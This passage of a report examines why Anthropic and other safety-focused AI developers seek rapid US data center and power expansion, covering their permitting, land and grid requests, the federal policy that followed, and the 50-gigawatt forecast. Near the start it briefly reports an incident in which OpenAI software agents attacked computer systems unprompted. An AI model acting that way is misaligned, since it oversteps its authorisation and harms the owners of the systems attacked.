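# Why safety-focused AI developers support rapid energy and data center expansion, and what it means for AI safety advocates

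## Who are the safety-focused developers, and why do they need so much electricity?

Anthropic is a US artificial intelligence company, best known for its Claude models. Former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it after disagreements there over ethics and safety, and it cites the dangers of AI as a reason it exists. Since 2025 it has also pressed the US government to help build data centers (the buildings that house the computer chips AI models run on) faster, along with the power plants and power lines that supply them.

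Calls to slow AI progress and to expand AI's electricity supply look hard to reconcile. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow how quickly they make their models more capable. He had in mind an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's software agents attacked computer systems without being asked to. A more capable swarm with the same faults, he wrote, "could have caused catastrophic damage". Fourteen months earlier, Anthropic's report *Build AI in America* (2025) had urged Washington to enable at least 50 gigawatts of electric capacity for AI by 2028. When Amodei joined President Trump at an energy summit in Pennsylvania, Anthropic called energy "central to winning the AI race".

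Some of the tension eases once one follows the company's reasoning, on which safety research itself requires building the most capable models.

### Which companies count

In this report, a safety-focused developer is a company that builds frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) and names reducing AI's dangers as a founding purpose. The label is based on how the company describes itself, and many people dispute it.

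Anthropic is the clearest case. It calls itself "a safety-first company" in *Making AI systems you can rely on*, and it is a public benefit corporation, a business whose legal form includes a social purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains the company's reasoning, starting from "scaling laws", the finding that AI models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data with more computation. If that continues, the paper argues, very powerful systems may arrive soon, and the results could be catastrophic because nobody knows how to make such systems behave well reliably. It also argues that at least one organization that cares about safety has to work on frontier models, because the most serious problems may appear only in models near human level and some safety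 techniques work only on large models.

That last claim is the most important one for explaining the demand for electricity, because a developer needs more computing power each year to stay at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that useful safety experiments on smaller, weaker models are conceivable, but it doesn't believe that this is the actual situation. It also concedes that research motivated by safety might speed up the arrival of dangerous technology, and describes the choice as a balancing act.

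The second part of the strategy is a "race to the top," Anthropic's term for competition in which a leading developer's safety practices push rivals to match them. As the critical essay *Don't rely on a race to the top* describes it, one company shows it can lead while still prioritizing safety, and safety then becomes a selling point that puts pressure on the others.

OpenAI qualifies as a safety-focused developer because its 2018 charter commits it to the research needed to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Unusually, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with and start helping any project that shares its values, takes safety seriously, and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. In a version of Anthropic's frontier argument, OpenAI holds that safety advocacy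 alone would be insufficient and that it must itself be at the cutting edge.

OpenAI's charter may no longer describe the company well. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, found that the company's tax filings for 2022 and 2023 spoke of AI that "safely benefits humanity", and that the 2024 filing dropped "safely". Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, takes this and the company's restructuring as a signal that profit now ranks above safety. OpenAI says its goal is the same despite the new wording. It has a point about the wording, because the new sentence closely follows the mission sentence in the 2018 charter, which also lacked "safely". It seems more telling that Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, leaves the charter's promise to stop competing out of *Our principles*. He does mention preventing catastrophic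 harm, and he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other developers on serious safety problems before going further.

Altman's case for construction also differs from Anthropic's. He defends "buying huge amounts of compute" (computing power) and "pushing to build datacenters all around the world" as the way to make AI cheap enough for everyone to share in the prosperity he expects from it. Safety research has little role in that part of his argument. So although OpenAI and Anthropic were founded on similar worries and both want many more data centers, their reasons partly differ, and an objection to one company's reasons may not apply to the other's.

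Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, fits the "safety-focused" label more loosely. Its stated aim is to build the next generation of AI "safely and responsibly", and its *Responsibility & Safety* page describes an internal council that reviews research and projects. But the company's account of its beginnings in 2010 stresses an interdisciplinary approach to building general AI and does not mention danger as the motive. This report uses Anthropic as its main case for that reason, and because Anthropic has published detailed requests on energy.

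Critics dispute the "safety-focused" label on two grounds. Some doubt that these companies are careful about AI itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI's risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning that race and was preparing to go public. He concludes that the industry should not police itself. According to Grist's *Even the 'good guys' of AI are locking in fossil fuels*, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, accused the company of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

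Environmental groups complain instead that the companies define safety too narrowly. The campaign group Climate Power (2026), in *Anthropic Is Now a Worse-Polluting Data Center Company Than Elon Musk*, writes scornfully that Anthropic "markets itself as the responsible AI lab". Charlie Cray of Greenpeace USA was more constructive, telling Grist that a company people regard as the most responsible of the AI giants ought to show that it can do better on climate too. Anthropic evidently sees some commercial risk here. It warned investors in its IPO filing that its brand faces "heightened scrutiny" over its perceived effects on society, the environment and safety, according to Raimonde, in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks*.

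Here, "safety advocates" means people and organizations that work outside the developers to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. Amodei has used the phrase to include Anthropic, but excluding the company makes it possible to examine how it and the advocates get along. "Data center opponents" means the residents, environmental groups and politicians who try to block, delay or put conditions on data centers. Their movement is now large enough that some states have pushed for moratoriums (temporary legal halts on new construction).

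### From computing power to electricity

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, and both making it and using it consist of arithmetic on those numbers. Many thousands of specialized chips do this arithmetic at once. They turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, so the building that houses them needs more power for cooling. Forecasts of AI's power use differ partly because some include only the chips and the equipment immediately around them, while others include the whole building.

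Each generation of chips does more computation per watt, but developers' demand for computation has grown faster. Anthropic wrote in its 2023 essay that the amount of computation used for the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year.

The work falls into two kinds, training and inference, which make different demands on the grid. In training, developers feed a model enormous amounts of data, from which it learns broad patterns. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write software. A single task takes far less computation than training, but the total grows quickly when millions of people and businesses use the model every day.

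Training is harder for a power company to supply than inference because the electricity must all reach one place. *Build AI in America* explains that developers train the largest models mostly within single data centers, since the chips have to work together as one physically linked cluster. Inference can be spread over many smaller sites, preferably near users, because distance adds delay. When Anthropic announced the report, it projected that it would need a 2 gigawatt data center to develop a single advanced model in 2027 and a 5 gigawatt one in 2028. By the company's own comparison, 5 gigawatts is between 40 and 50 percent of New York City's peak demand. Anthropic also projected that inference across the industry would need at least as much power as training. It made these forecasts in mid-2025, while it was asking for the electricity.

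A gigawatt (GW) is one billion watts. It measures capacity, the power that a plant can supply or a data center can draw at one moment. Energy is power used over time, measured in gigawatt-hours (GWh). A 1 GW data center that ran at full capacity all year would use 8,760 GWh, because a year has 8,760 hours. If it averaged 70 percent of capacity, it would use 6,132 GWh, but the power system would still have to be able to deliver the full gigawatt when demand peaked.

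People on both sides of the data center debate confuse capacity with energy. Capacity determines how many power plants and lines are needed, while fuel use and emissions depend mostly on energy. Anthropic's request for 50 GW refers to capacity, so estimating a year's electricity use and pollution also requires knowing how hard the equipment runs and what generates the power.

### What a data center needs before it can run

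A large project includes the data center, the power plants that supply it, and the transmission lines that connect them. Each can need its own land-use and environmental permits at the federal, state or local level. The steps below are in roughly the usual order, although developers pursue several at the same time.

**Land-use permit.** A city or county decides whether its zoning rules allow a data center on the site, and a large one often needs a rezoning or a special permit. Residents normally have the most influence at this stage, because planning boards and elected councils hold public hearings, and council members who ignore residents' objections may lose their seats. Anthropic's report calls state and local zoning "especially onerous" and one of the most common causes of failed energy projects. The survey it cites for this covered developers of wind and solar farms, so it is only indirect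 evidence about data centers.

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to review a project's environmental effects before approving it. The law applies to federal decisions, such as leasing federal land, so a data center on private land may never need a NEPA review. Separate laws protect air, water, endangered species and historic places. Gas turbines, for example, generally need an air permit, usually from a state agency. Residents can comment on full environmental reviews and major air permits, and can sue if an agency breaks the rules. The agency must consider their comments but doesn't have to follow them. When an agency applies a "categorical exclusion", which exempts a whole class of projects from detailed review, the public has much less to comment on.

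A developer can buy electricity from a utility or arrange its own generation. If the utility must build new plants, a state commission commonly reviews the plan and its cost, and consumer groups and members of the public can take part. Generating power at the data center's site, known as behind-the-meter power, avoids much of the wait for a grid connection, though states generally require separate approval for it. Many developers are taking some version of this approach. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counted 177 GW of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centers, some of which will presumably never be built.

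**Transmission.** Few sites already have lines that can carry several extra gigawatts. Connecting a data center often requires new or upgraded lines and substations, as Anthropic's *Covering electricity price increases* acknowledges. State utility commissions usually approve the routes, and landowners and residents along them can object in the proceedings. According to Anthropic's report, new projects since 2005 have taken more than ten years on average to approve and build, and the country built 55 miles of high-voltage line in 2023, down from an average of 1,700 miles a year between 2010 and 2014.

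**Interconnection** is the approval and physical work needed to join a power plant or a large consumer to the grid. Engineers at the utility or the regional grid operator study whether the system can take the new connection and what upgrades it needs. Residents have almost no say at this point, although they may have one later if a state commission decides who pays. Anthropic puts the typical wait for power plants at four to six years. The wait may be longer or shorter for a data center joining the grid as a customer.

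Before Anthropic complained about delays, the Biden White House's *AI Assessment* (2025) had recommended faster interconnection and categorical exclusions for transmission.

All of these approvals except interconnection must come before construction starts, which is difficult for a company that needs to build quickly. Anthropic expected a frontier data center to take 18 to 24 months to build, so a site meant to run in 2028 had to clear its permits by 2026. A delay in any one approval could hold up the whole project, though generating power on site might let part of the data center start operating early.

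A project on federal land needs no state or local land-use permit, so it goes through NEPA review instead of the public hearing where neighbors have the most influence. In its report, Anthropic recommends federal sites partly for this reason, describing the change as "swapping out" local zoning for a review that the federal government can accelerate.

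## What has Anthropic asked the US government to do?

Anthropic has asked for help with land, permits, power lines and grid connections. It has also argued that the government could be justified in forcing utilities to connect AI data centers if nothing else works. It made most of these requests between March and July 2025, and the Trump administration acted on several of them almost immediately.

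### From a short list to a detailed plan

Anthropic made its first requests on 6 March 2025, after the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited suggestions for a national AI Action Plan. *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* (Jones, 2025) counted the company among the first technology companies to publish a response. Anthropic's submission (2025) proposed a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for the AI industry by 2027.

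The energy requests in the submission were short and general. Anthropic wanted federal agencies to speed up permits and transmission approvals, and to work with states and localities to reduce their requirements. It also suggested directing existing federal funds toward energy projects and putting power plants and data centers together on federal property. It warned that without more power, American developers might have to move abroad. It said some authoritarian governments were already trying to attract them with cheap energy, and that a model kept in such a country would be easier to steal.

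Amodei made the argument at the Pennsylvania Energy and Innovation Summit at Carnegie Mellon University on 15 July. Anthropic's announcement for the event said that the country controlling the energy for frontier AI would shape innovation, economic competition and democratic values. It called for support from both parties but made no detailed legal requests. Anthropic also gave the university $2 million, half for research on using AI to manage the grid and half for a program that teaches school students cybersecurity.

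*Build AI in America* gave the details six days later. Anthropic addressed the report to the executive branch, which it said could make the expansion possible without new powers from Congress. The March submission had asked for 50 *additional* gigawatts by 2027, but the July report said the AI sector would need at least 50 gigawatts *in total* by 2028. Anthropic also pushed its forecast back a year, without explanation, and now expected training a single model to require 5 gigawatts in 2028 rather than 2027.

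Anthropic built its plan for training sites around a 2028 deadline and justified its most forceful proposals by how little time was left. If the demand arrives later, ordinary permitting has more time to work and the case for bypassing it is weaker.

### Federal land and environmental review

For training sites, Anthropic mainly proposes that the Defense and Energy Departments lease land to developers. Developers on this land would avoid state and local zoning and some other state restrictions. The Bureau of Land Management, which manages large areas of the western United States, would lease nearby land for power plants.

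Anthropic favored the West partly because the bureau had already studied the effects of solar farms on more than 30 million acres there. Most of the country's land suitable for conventional geothermal power is also in western states. Developers could still build on private land.

The report says that the government must choose sites carefully. They should have good air quality and adequate power lines, be away from wetlands and endangered species, and not harm nearby communities. These criteria are sensible, but most of them also speed up development, because a site with fewer environmental problems needs fewer permits. The report proposes no new way for residents to enforce these criteria.

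These projects would still need a NEPA review, but Anthropic proposed several ways to shorten it. One was a "programmatic" review, in which an agency studies the general environmental effects of data centers before anyone picks a site. When a developer later chooses one, the agency can use the general study to meet some or all of NEPA's requirements. Agencies could also reuse older studies of particular places for this purpose. Anthropic's example for data centers was a 2024 Navy assessment of a project at Naval Air Station Lemoore in California.

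Anthropic also wanted more categorical exclusions from NEPA review. A 2023 law lets agencies adopt each other's exclusions. The report singles out an Air Force exclusion for projects that resemble earlier ones with insignificant effects in a similar setting, and suggests that the Bureau of Land Management use it for geothermal plants.

Anthropic goes further in some of its proposals, asking agencies to write national security exemptions into their NEPA rules so that large training sites could get faster reviews, and asking the administration to work with Congress on a narrow NEPA exemption for AI data centers on federal land. If Congress passed that exemption, a data center could avoid both the local zoning hearing and the federal review meant to replace it. Laws protecting air, water, wildlife and historic places would still apply, but the public would lose its broadest opportunities to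 comment on the project.

### Air permits, wetlands and backup generators

Anthropic also looked for flexibility in those other laws. A large new source of air pollution generally needs a New Source Review permit before construction starts. Anthropic thought the standard permitting process might often be fast enough, especially if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) helped the state agencies that run it. But it also suggested two possible ways to avoid that process. The government could examine whether an existing exemption for federal contracts, loans and grants covers data centers on leased federal land, and the EPA could consider letting states write national security exemptions into their own rules.

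For wetlands, Anthropic asked the Army Corps of Engineers to create a "nationwide permit", a standing approval that would speed up federal reviews for AI data centers. It hoped that careful siting would avoid most problems with endangered species. Anthropic noted that if siting wasn't enough, the government could use the national security exemption in the Endangered Species Act after the required consultations.

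Anthropic asked the EPA to consider making it easier for data centers to run their backup generators outside emergencies when this would help a project connect to the grid or otherwise move forward. Data centers keep these generators, which are often diesel, for power cuts, and federal rules restrict how much they can run at other times. Anthropic probably reasons that a data center able to power itself on the busiest days puts less strain on the grid, so a utility can connect it sooner. In the proposal, Anthropic states only one limit, that the change be consistent with grid reliability, and doesn't mention air quality for people who live near the generators.

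### Power lines and grid connections

Anthropic proposed that the federal government, instead of state utility commissions, approve selected transmission lines. The simplest way to do this is to run a line entirely across federal land, where it needs no state or local transmission approval.

Elsewhere, the Energy Department could become a partner in a private company's transmission line under section 1222 of the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The department argued in 2016 that states cannot regulate the federal government unless Congress waives its immunity, and that Congress didn't do so in this law. By that reasoning, the department could approve the line in place of the state. Section 1222 covers only the regions where two federal power agencies operate, but Anthropic pointed to a similar power in the 2021 infrastructure law.

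Anthropic wanted to limit these powers to lines within one state that were at most a few dozen miles long. It also argued that federal approval would protect ratepayers, because the government could make developers pay for the line. That may be right, but the change would also take the decision away from the state officials who usually handle objections to a line's route. For longer lines, Anthropic supported federal "corridors" where the Energy Department has greater authority over permits. It conceded that the studies needed to create them would probably take too long to help by 2028.

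Anthropic wanted to cut the typical wait for a grid connection to two or three years, down from four to six. It doubted that many developers could avoid the wait by building 5 gigawatts of generation next to a data center by 2028. Even the largest American nuclear plants produce about 4 to 4.5 gigawatts.

Most of Anthropic's interconnection proposals leave the decision to utilities. Utilities could study several applications together, automate some of the engineering tests, auction places in the queue, or sooner connect customers that agree to use less power at peak times. They could also prioritize projects critical for national security, which Anthropic says include large training sites. Other projects would then wait longer unless utilities processed more applications overall.

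Compulsion is the last resort. Anthropic identified two laws that might allow it:

- **The Defense Production Act** lets the President prioritize or allocate goods and services for national defense. Anthropic argues that connecting customers to the grid is a service, and that leadership in frontier AI helps democratic countries keep their military advantage. It believes that the President "could be justified" in ordering connections for frontier training sites, but only if the site needs the connection and no other means of providing it is available.
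- **Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act** lets the Secretary of Energy order temporary connections in an emergency, including one caused by a "sudden increase" in demand for electricity. The Secretary would have to renew the order every 90 days.

Section 202(c) looks like a poor fit. A data center needs power for many years, and an increase in demand hardly seems sudden when the companies causing it forecast it three years ahead. Anthropic suggested only that the Secretary explore whether the conditions exist.

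Anthropic admitted that forcing utilities to act could be difficult for operational and political reasons. It presented the whole report as a set of options, some of them costly, and said that the United States should not adopt China's approach to permitting. Anthropic did not go as far as demanding forced connections, but it pointed out that the powers exist and described when a president would be right to use one of them.

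### Who pays, and what developers must do in return

*Build AI in America* says developers should pay for the transmission lines they need, and Anthropic's post introducing the report said the proposals could keep prices low for ratepayers. Taxpayers would still take on some of the risk. Anthropic wanted the Energy Department to lend more to transmission developers from credit lines totaling $5.75 billion. It also proposed loan guarantees for companies that make transformers and circuit breakers, and strategic reserves that the government would fill by guaranteeing purchases when prices fell below a certain level.

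Anthropic said it wanted the loan guarantees partly because manufacturers hesitate to expand in case demand for power from AI weakens. The guarantees would therefore shift part of the cost from manufacturers to the public if that happened.

The report's proposals would give Anthropic's rivals the same help as Anthropic, and no developer would have to meet a safety or security standard to receive federal land, a faster permit or a grid connection. The only new security requirement in the report concerns imported grid equipment, which might contain hidden "backdoors". Some measures apply only to projects that matter for national security, but a project could qualify regardless of how careful its developer is.

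The March submission also asked for safety measures, in chapters separate from the one on electricity. Anthropic wanted the government to keep its AI Safety Institute and build up its ability to test powerful models. It said the government should require developers to test for critical national security risks if evidence showed that AI systems posed them. It also called for new physical and cyber security standards for the computing clusters that train and run AI models. That request comes just before the electricity chapter, but Anthropic didn't make access to the power conditional on meeting the standards.

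President Biden had made a similar connection in his January 2025 order on AI infrastructure (Federal Register, 2025), which told the Defense and Energy Departments to look for federal sites they could lease for frontier AI data centers. Applicants would have to propose security measures, and the departments would consider safety and security when choosing among applicants. The leases would also require developers to obtain enough new clean power to match their electricity use hour by hour. A White House fact sheet in the American Presidency Project listed stronger lab-security requirements among developers' contractual obligations.

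Safety and security measures were only one of the order's 16 selection criteria, and the departments could set a criterion aside if they didn't think it served national defense, national security or the public interest. Still, the order showed that the government could ask developers for safety measures in exchange for land. Six months later, Anthropic proposed a similar use of federal land without the safety conditions. It may have expected the Trump administration to reject them, or preferred safety laws that bind every developer, including those that build on private land.

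### What became federal policy

The White House released its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, two days after Anthropic published its report. President Trump also issued an executive order on data center permits that day, as Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Seeks to Streamline Federal Permitting for Data Centers* explains. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), covers several of Anthropic's requests.

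| What Anthropic asked for | What the July 2025 order does |
|---|---|
| Federal land for data centers | Tells the Interior and Energy Departments to authorize suitable sites, and the Defense Department to lease land on military bases when it sees a need |
| More categorical exclusions from NEPA | Gives agencies 10 days to identify useful existing exclusions and starts work on new ones |
| A nationwide wetlands permit | Gives the Army 180 days to review whether data centers need one |
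| Easier air permits | Tells the EPA to help speed up permits by writing or changing rules under the Clean Air Act and other laws |
| Loans and guarantees for power lines and grid equipment | Starts a program of financial support that can include loans, grants and tax incentives, with data centers themselves eligible |

Parts of the order go beyond what Anthropic requested. Anthropic proposed its strongest measures only for gigawatt-scale training sites, but the order covers any AI data center that adds more than 100 megawatts (0.1 gigawatts) of demand. The order also presumes that federal financial support for less than half of a project's cost does not trigger a NEPA review.

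Anthropic asked for an "all of the above" energy policy. It thought that solar, batteries and geothermal might be the most economical choices for training sites over the next few years, and warned that restricting developers' options could make American AI less competitive. The administration was more selective. The order lists equipment for gas, coal, nuclear, geothermal and other "dispatchable" sources, which operators can turn on when needed, but doesn't name wind or solar. The Action Plan also favors dispatchable power, and ESA's *President Trump Targets Accelerating Artificial Intelligence Deployment in Recent Executive Actions* (2025) interprets this preference as excluding renewables like wind and solar.

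The order doesn't mention forced interconnection or the Energy Department's power to approve transmission lines in place of states. The administration may still use them, because Anthropic chose powers that already exist in law.

Trump's order also revoked Biden's, ending the plan to weigh developers' security measures and require new clean power at federal sites, and added no comparable conditions. Anthropic got much of what it wanted on land and permits, but under a policy that required less of developers than the one in force when it wrote its March submission.

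It is hard to know how much of this Anthropic caused. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* says that many of the plan's recommendations reflected the company's March submission. The two overlap, but the government was already moving in this direction. Biden had ordered a search for federal sites in January, and Bisnow's *Energy Department Identifies Federal Land For Data Centers, Power Plants* reports that the Energy Department asked companies in April for information about using its land. *Build AI in America* came out two days before Trump signed an order, too late to have shaped much of it unless officials had seen the report in advance.

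Anthropic applauded the faster permitting and praised the plan's support for safety research and government testing of models. It also publicly criticized the administration for allowing exports of an advanced Nvidia chip to China, and said the plan should do more to make developers publish information about their safety testing. It didn't make its support for construction depend on these disagreements.

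### Slow progress on federal land

The day after the order, the Department of Energy named four sites for AI data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Only the Idaho site is in the West, where Anthropic had hoped to combine data centers with solar and geothermal power on nearby federal land. In September 2025, officials invited proposals for every site except Paducah, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025).

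Savannah River shows how long the next steps can take. In July 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency in charge of the site, announced that it had picked the company Amentum to *negotiate* a lease. NNSA (2026) described a 1 gigawatt data center with its own power source, a fifth of the capacity Anthropic expected a single training site to need in 2028. The American Nuclear Society's *Private-sector data center plans advance for Paducah and Savannah River sites* reports that NextEra Energy is to develop 2 gigawatts of new gas power at Paducah.

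Anthropic had outlined a much faster timetable, in which the government would choose developers by the end of 2025 and finish NEPA reviews by June 2026. It described these dates as targets, not forecasts. At Savannah River, the government missed the first target by more than six months. Projects that avoid local zoning can evidently still be delayed, because the government has to choose a developer and agree on a lease.

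### What changed in 2026

Anthropic's requests have become less specific. In February 2026, it wrote that the US AI sector would need at least 50 gigawatts "over the next several years", and no longer gave a 2028 deadline. It still supported permitting reform and faster transmission and interconnection.

In the infrastructure part of its 2026 policy page, Anthropic also says that permitting rules need to change. It cites *Build AI in America* in support of faster permits for geothermal, gas and nuclear projects and faster approval of long-distance power lines. The page doesn't mention the report's gigawatt target or its proposals on federal land and forced interconnection. Anthropic hasn't disowned these, since it still directs readers to the report, but they are no longer in its summary of what it wants.

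The page puts more emphasis on who pays. In 2025, Anthropic argued that developers should pay for particular transmission lines. Anthropic now says that the companies building AI infrastructure should pay for it, and that the whole industry should follow Anthropic's pledge on electricity costs.

Anthropic is also "actively exploring" data centers in other democratic countries. This is consistent with its 2025 warning about companies moving abroad, whose security concerns were mainly about authoritarian governments. But if Anthropic can build safely in allied countries, a US power shortage seems less urgent, and overriding state regulators or utilities becomes harder to justify.

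Anthropic's requests on safety have become firmer. It now wants governments to require developers of the most capable models to test for catastrophic risks, bring in independent evaluators and disclose safety incidents. These rules would apply to developers wherever they build, while a condition on federal leases would cover only those building on federal land. But Anthropic still asks for safety rules and faster permits separately, and it supports faster permits even if governments don't adopt the safety rules first.

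## How sound is the estimate of 50 gigawatts by 2028?

The 50-gigawatt total looks plausible, although the US may not reach it until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic's forecast for individual training sites has held up less well. Those sites were its reason for proposing the most forceful measures, such as compulsory grid connections. Whether the country needs that much power depends on a premise that Anthropic states but barely defends.

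### How Anthropic reached the number

In one of its two calculations, Anthropic started with the 5 GW site it expected to need for a single training run in 2028 and assumed that "a handful" of American companies would need similar sites. Four or five companies at 5 GW each gives its figure of 20 to 25 GW. Adding an equal amount for inference gives 40 to 50 GW, so 50 GW is the top of the range unless inference needs more power than training.

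The other calculation starts from a forecast, cited by Anthropic, that AI could require 117 GW globally by 2028. Anthropic notes that the US accounts for almost half of the power data centers use today. If the US kept that share, it would need somewhat more than 50 GW. Anthropic doesn't show this multiplication, but it concludes that the country must be ready to operate at least 50 GW to "keep pace with global AI growth".

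I see two reasons to think the training calculation runs high.

Anthropic took the 5 GW figure from a forecast for "by 2028-2030" and used the earliest year. The 50 GW total may also count some data centers twice. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), from the electric power industry's research institute, EPRI, explains that a training run lasts only some months, after which companies can use the same chips for other work, including inference. But Anthropic left out smaller training runs and experiments, and including them would raise the total.

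### What the cited forecasts measure

Anthropic supports its total with three outside forecasts from SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies AI and semiconductors; RAND, a policy research institute; and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), which does energy research for the federal government.

| Forecast for 2028 | Area | What it counts | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | US | AI computing equipment, without cooling | 56 GW |
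| RAND | World | AI data centers | 117 GW |
| Berkeley Lab | US | All data centers, including those that don't run AI | 74–132 GW |

Including cooling and other building systems would raise the SemiAnalysis figure to roughly 67 to 78 GW, using the ratios that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, applies to large data centers. RAND's *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025) extrapolates from the growth of AI chip production to a total of 68 GW in 2027 and 327 GW in 2030, which implies growth of almost 70 percent a year. A modest slowdown in chip production would therefore make a large difference by 2028.

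The Berkeley Lab figure is the easiest to misread. According to Berkeley Lab, the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) mainly forecasts energy use, which it puts at 325 to 580 terawatt-hours (thousands of gigawatt-hours) for US data centers in 2028. That is an average of 37 to 66 GW over the year. The higher range of 74 to 132 GW is the capacity of the data centers' grid connections, assuming they use only half of it on average. Anthropic wrote that data centers would "operate using" 74 to 132 GW, which makes that capacity sound like the power they draw.

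If AI data centers also ran at half their capacity on average, 50 GW of them would use about 219 TWh a year, slightly more than all US data centers used in 2024. They wouldn't necessarily need 50 GW of new power plants. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) cautions that the generation a grid must add can differ from the connection capacity that data centers request.

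### Newer forecasts

In their update, Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centers will use 464 TWh of electricity in 2028, in the middle of the lab's earlier range. Again assuming that data centers use half of their connected capacity on average, they would need about 106 GW of connections. AI would have to make up nearly half of that to reach 50 GW, which is quite plausible given how much of the growth comes from AI.

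Others expect more. Semafor's *US data center load set to double by 2028, report finds* (2026) describes a Bloom Energy forecast of about 150 GW for all US data centers in 2028, up from 80 GW in 2025. Bloom sells equipment for generating power on site, so it benefits when customers worry about the grid. Analysts also disagree about recent load, and Berkeley Lab's method gives only about 44 GW for 2024.

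There are good reasons to distrust the highest forecasts. London Economics International (2025) found that projected US demand exceeded the chips available worldwide after other countries were served. It concluded that developers were requesting connections for more data centers than they planned to build. Meeting the US projections would take 90 percent of global chip supply through 2030, which the firm called "unrealistic", according to CIO Dive. The firm wrote the study for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, but events in Ohio support its conclusion. Regulators there ordered large data centers to pay for at least 85 percent of the energy they sign up for, even if they use less. Requests to the utility AEP Ohio then fell from over 30 GW to 13 GW, according to S&P Global (2025).

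This is a bigger problem for forecasts that add up connection requests than for Berkeley Lab's, which starts from chip shipments. But the lab's forecast is also biased upward. Because they lacked better data, its researchers assumed that all the specialized AI chips that companies such as Google design for themselves would go to the US. When they tested a scenario with 15 percent fewer AI chips, electricity use in 2030 was about 11 percent lower.

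Forecasts have also been too low. Berkeley Lab failed to foresee the growth of AI servers in its 2016 study, and Data Center Dynamics reports that actual use in 2018 exceeded every scenario in that study. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) explains that forecasts that are too high can leave ratepayers paying for unnecessary construction, while those that are too low raise the risk of blackouts.

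### How much AI capacity is there now?

Public figures that cover only AI capacity are rough. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* puts sales of AI chips through 2025 at the equivalent of 20.2 million Nvidia H100s, which analysts use as a yardstick. Elon Musk's first Colossus data center in Memphis needed about 150 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, according to EPRI. At that rate, the chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 GW worldwide. The real number may well be lower, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

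EPRI assumed that half of the world's AI capacity was in the US. That would put the American total at 10 to 15 GW in early 2026, allowing for more efficient chips. EPRI also found that several methods of projecting demand gave growth of 60 to 70 percent a year. At that rate, a total of 15 GW would pass 50 GW in the second half of 2028, and a total of 10 GW would pass it during 2029. EPRI itself started from a lower estimate, 5 GW in 2025, and expected the US to exceed 50 GW by 2030.

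So Anthropic's total is at the early end of a reasonable range. These calculations could easily be off by a year in either direction, and they all assume that growth continues at its recent pace.

### Are the 2 and 5 gigawatt training sites on schedule?

The 2 GW site is roughly on schedule, but the 5 GW site probably isn't. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed the site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest operating AI data center. Epoch AI estimates the site's power capacity for computing hardware alone at 1,037 megawatts. Multiplying by 1.2, Epoch AI's usual allowance for cooling and other systems at companies like Amazon, gives about 1.2 GW for the whole site.

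Epoch AI expects New Carlisle to reach 1.925 GW of IT power in 2028, or about 2.3 GW in total. That is a little later than Anthropic's forecast of 2 GW in 2027. Musk's Colossus 2 could reach about 2.1 GW in 2027, but Anthropic is only one of its users.

The largest planned site on the list, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, would have about 2.7 GW in 2028, well short of 5 GW. The five largest planned sites would together have 11 to 13 GW, about half of what Anthropic expected frontier training to require that year. Epoch AI's estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and an error of that size wouldn't make up the difference.

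A 5 GW site could still appear. Epoch AI lists planned data centers only after construction begins, and its *AI data centers* describes the largest ones going from empty land to operation in under two years. But a developer would have to start very soon to finish in 2028. Companies could instead train one model across several sites. Google has done this with its Gemini models, and EPRI reports that developers have synchronized data centers 15 to 50 miles apart.

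Some outside forecasters expected much smaller training runs in 2028. EPRI projected 1 to 2 GW for the largest run in 2028 and more than 4 GW by 2030. RAND, whose worldwide total Anthropic cites, estimated that training could require up to 1 GW at a single location by 2028, according to TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*. With runs of 1 to 2 GW, four or five companies would need 4 to 10 GW for frontier training, not 20 to 25. These figures may be hard to check against new construction, because a company that builds a 2 GW data center might not use all of it for one model.

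Better chips may let Anthropic train the models it had in mind with much less electricity than it forecast, so falling short of 50 gigawatts wouldn't necessarily mean falling short on computing power. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024. It also projected that Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana would have about twice New Carlisle's computing power in early 2028, even though Hyperion's planned IT power is lower.

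The total can therefore be about right even if the training forecast is wrong, as long as inference and smaller projects make up the difference. This matters for policy because the case for special federal powers was that a few sites would each need 5 GW at once, whereas companies can spread inference over many ordinary sites.

### Has China built ten times as much?

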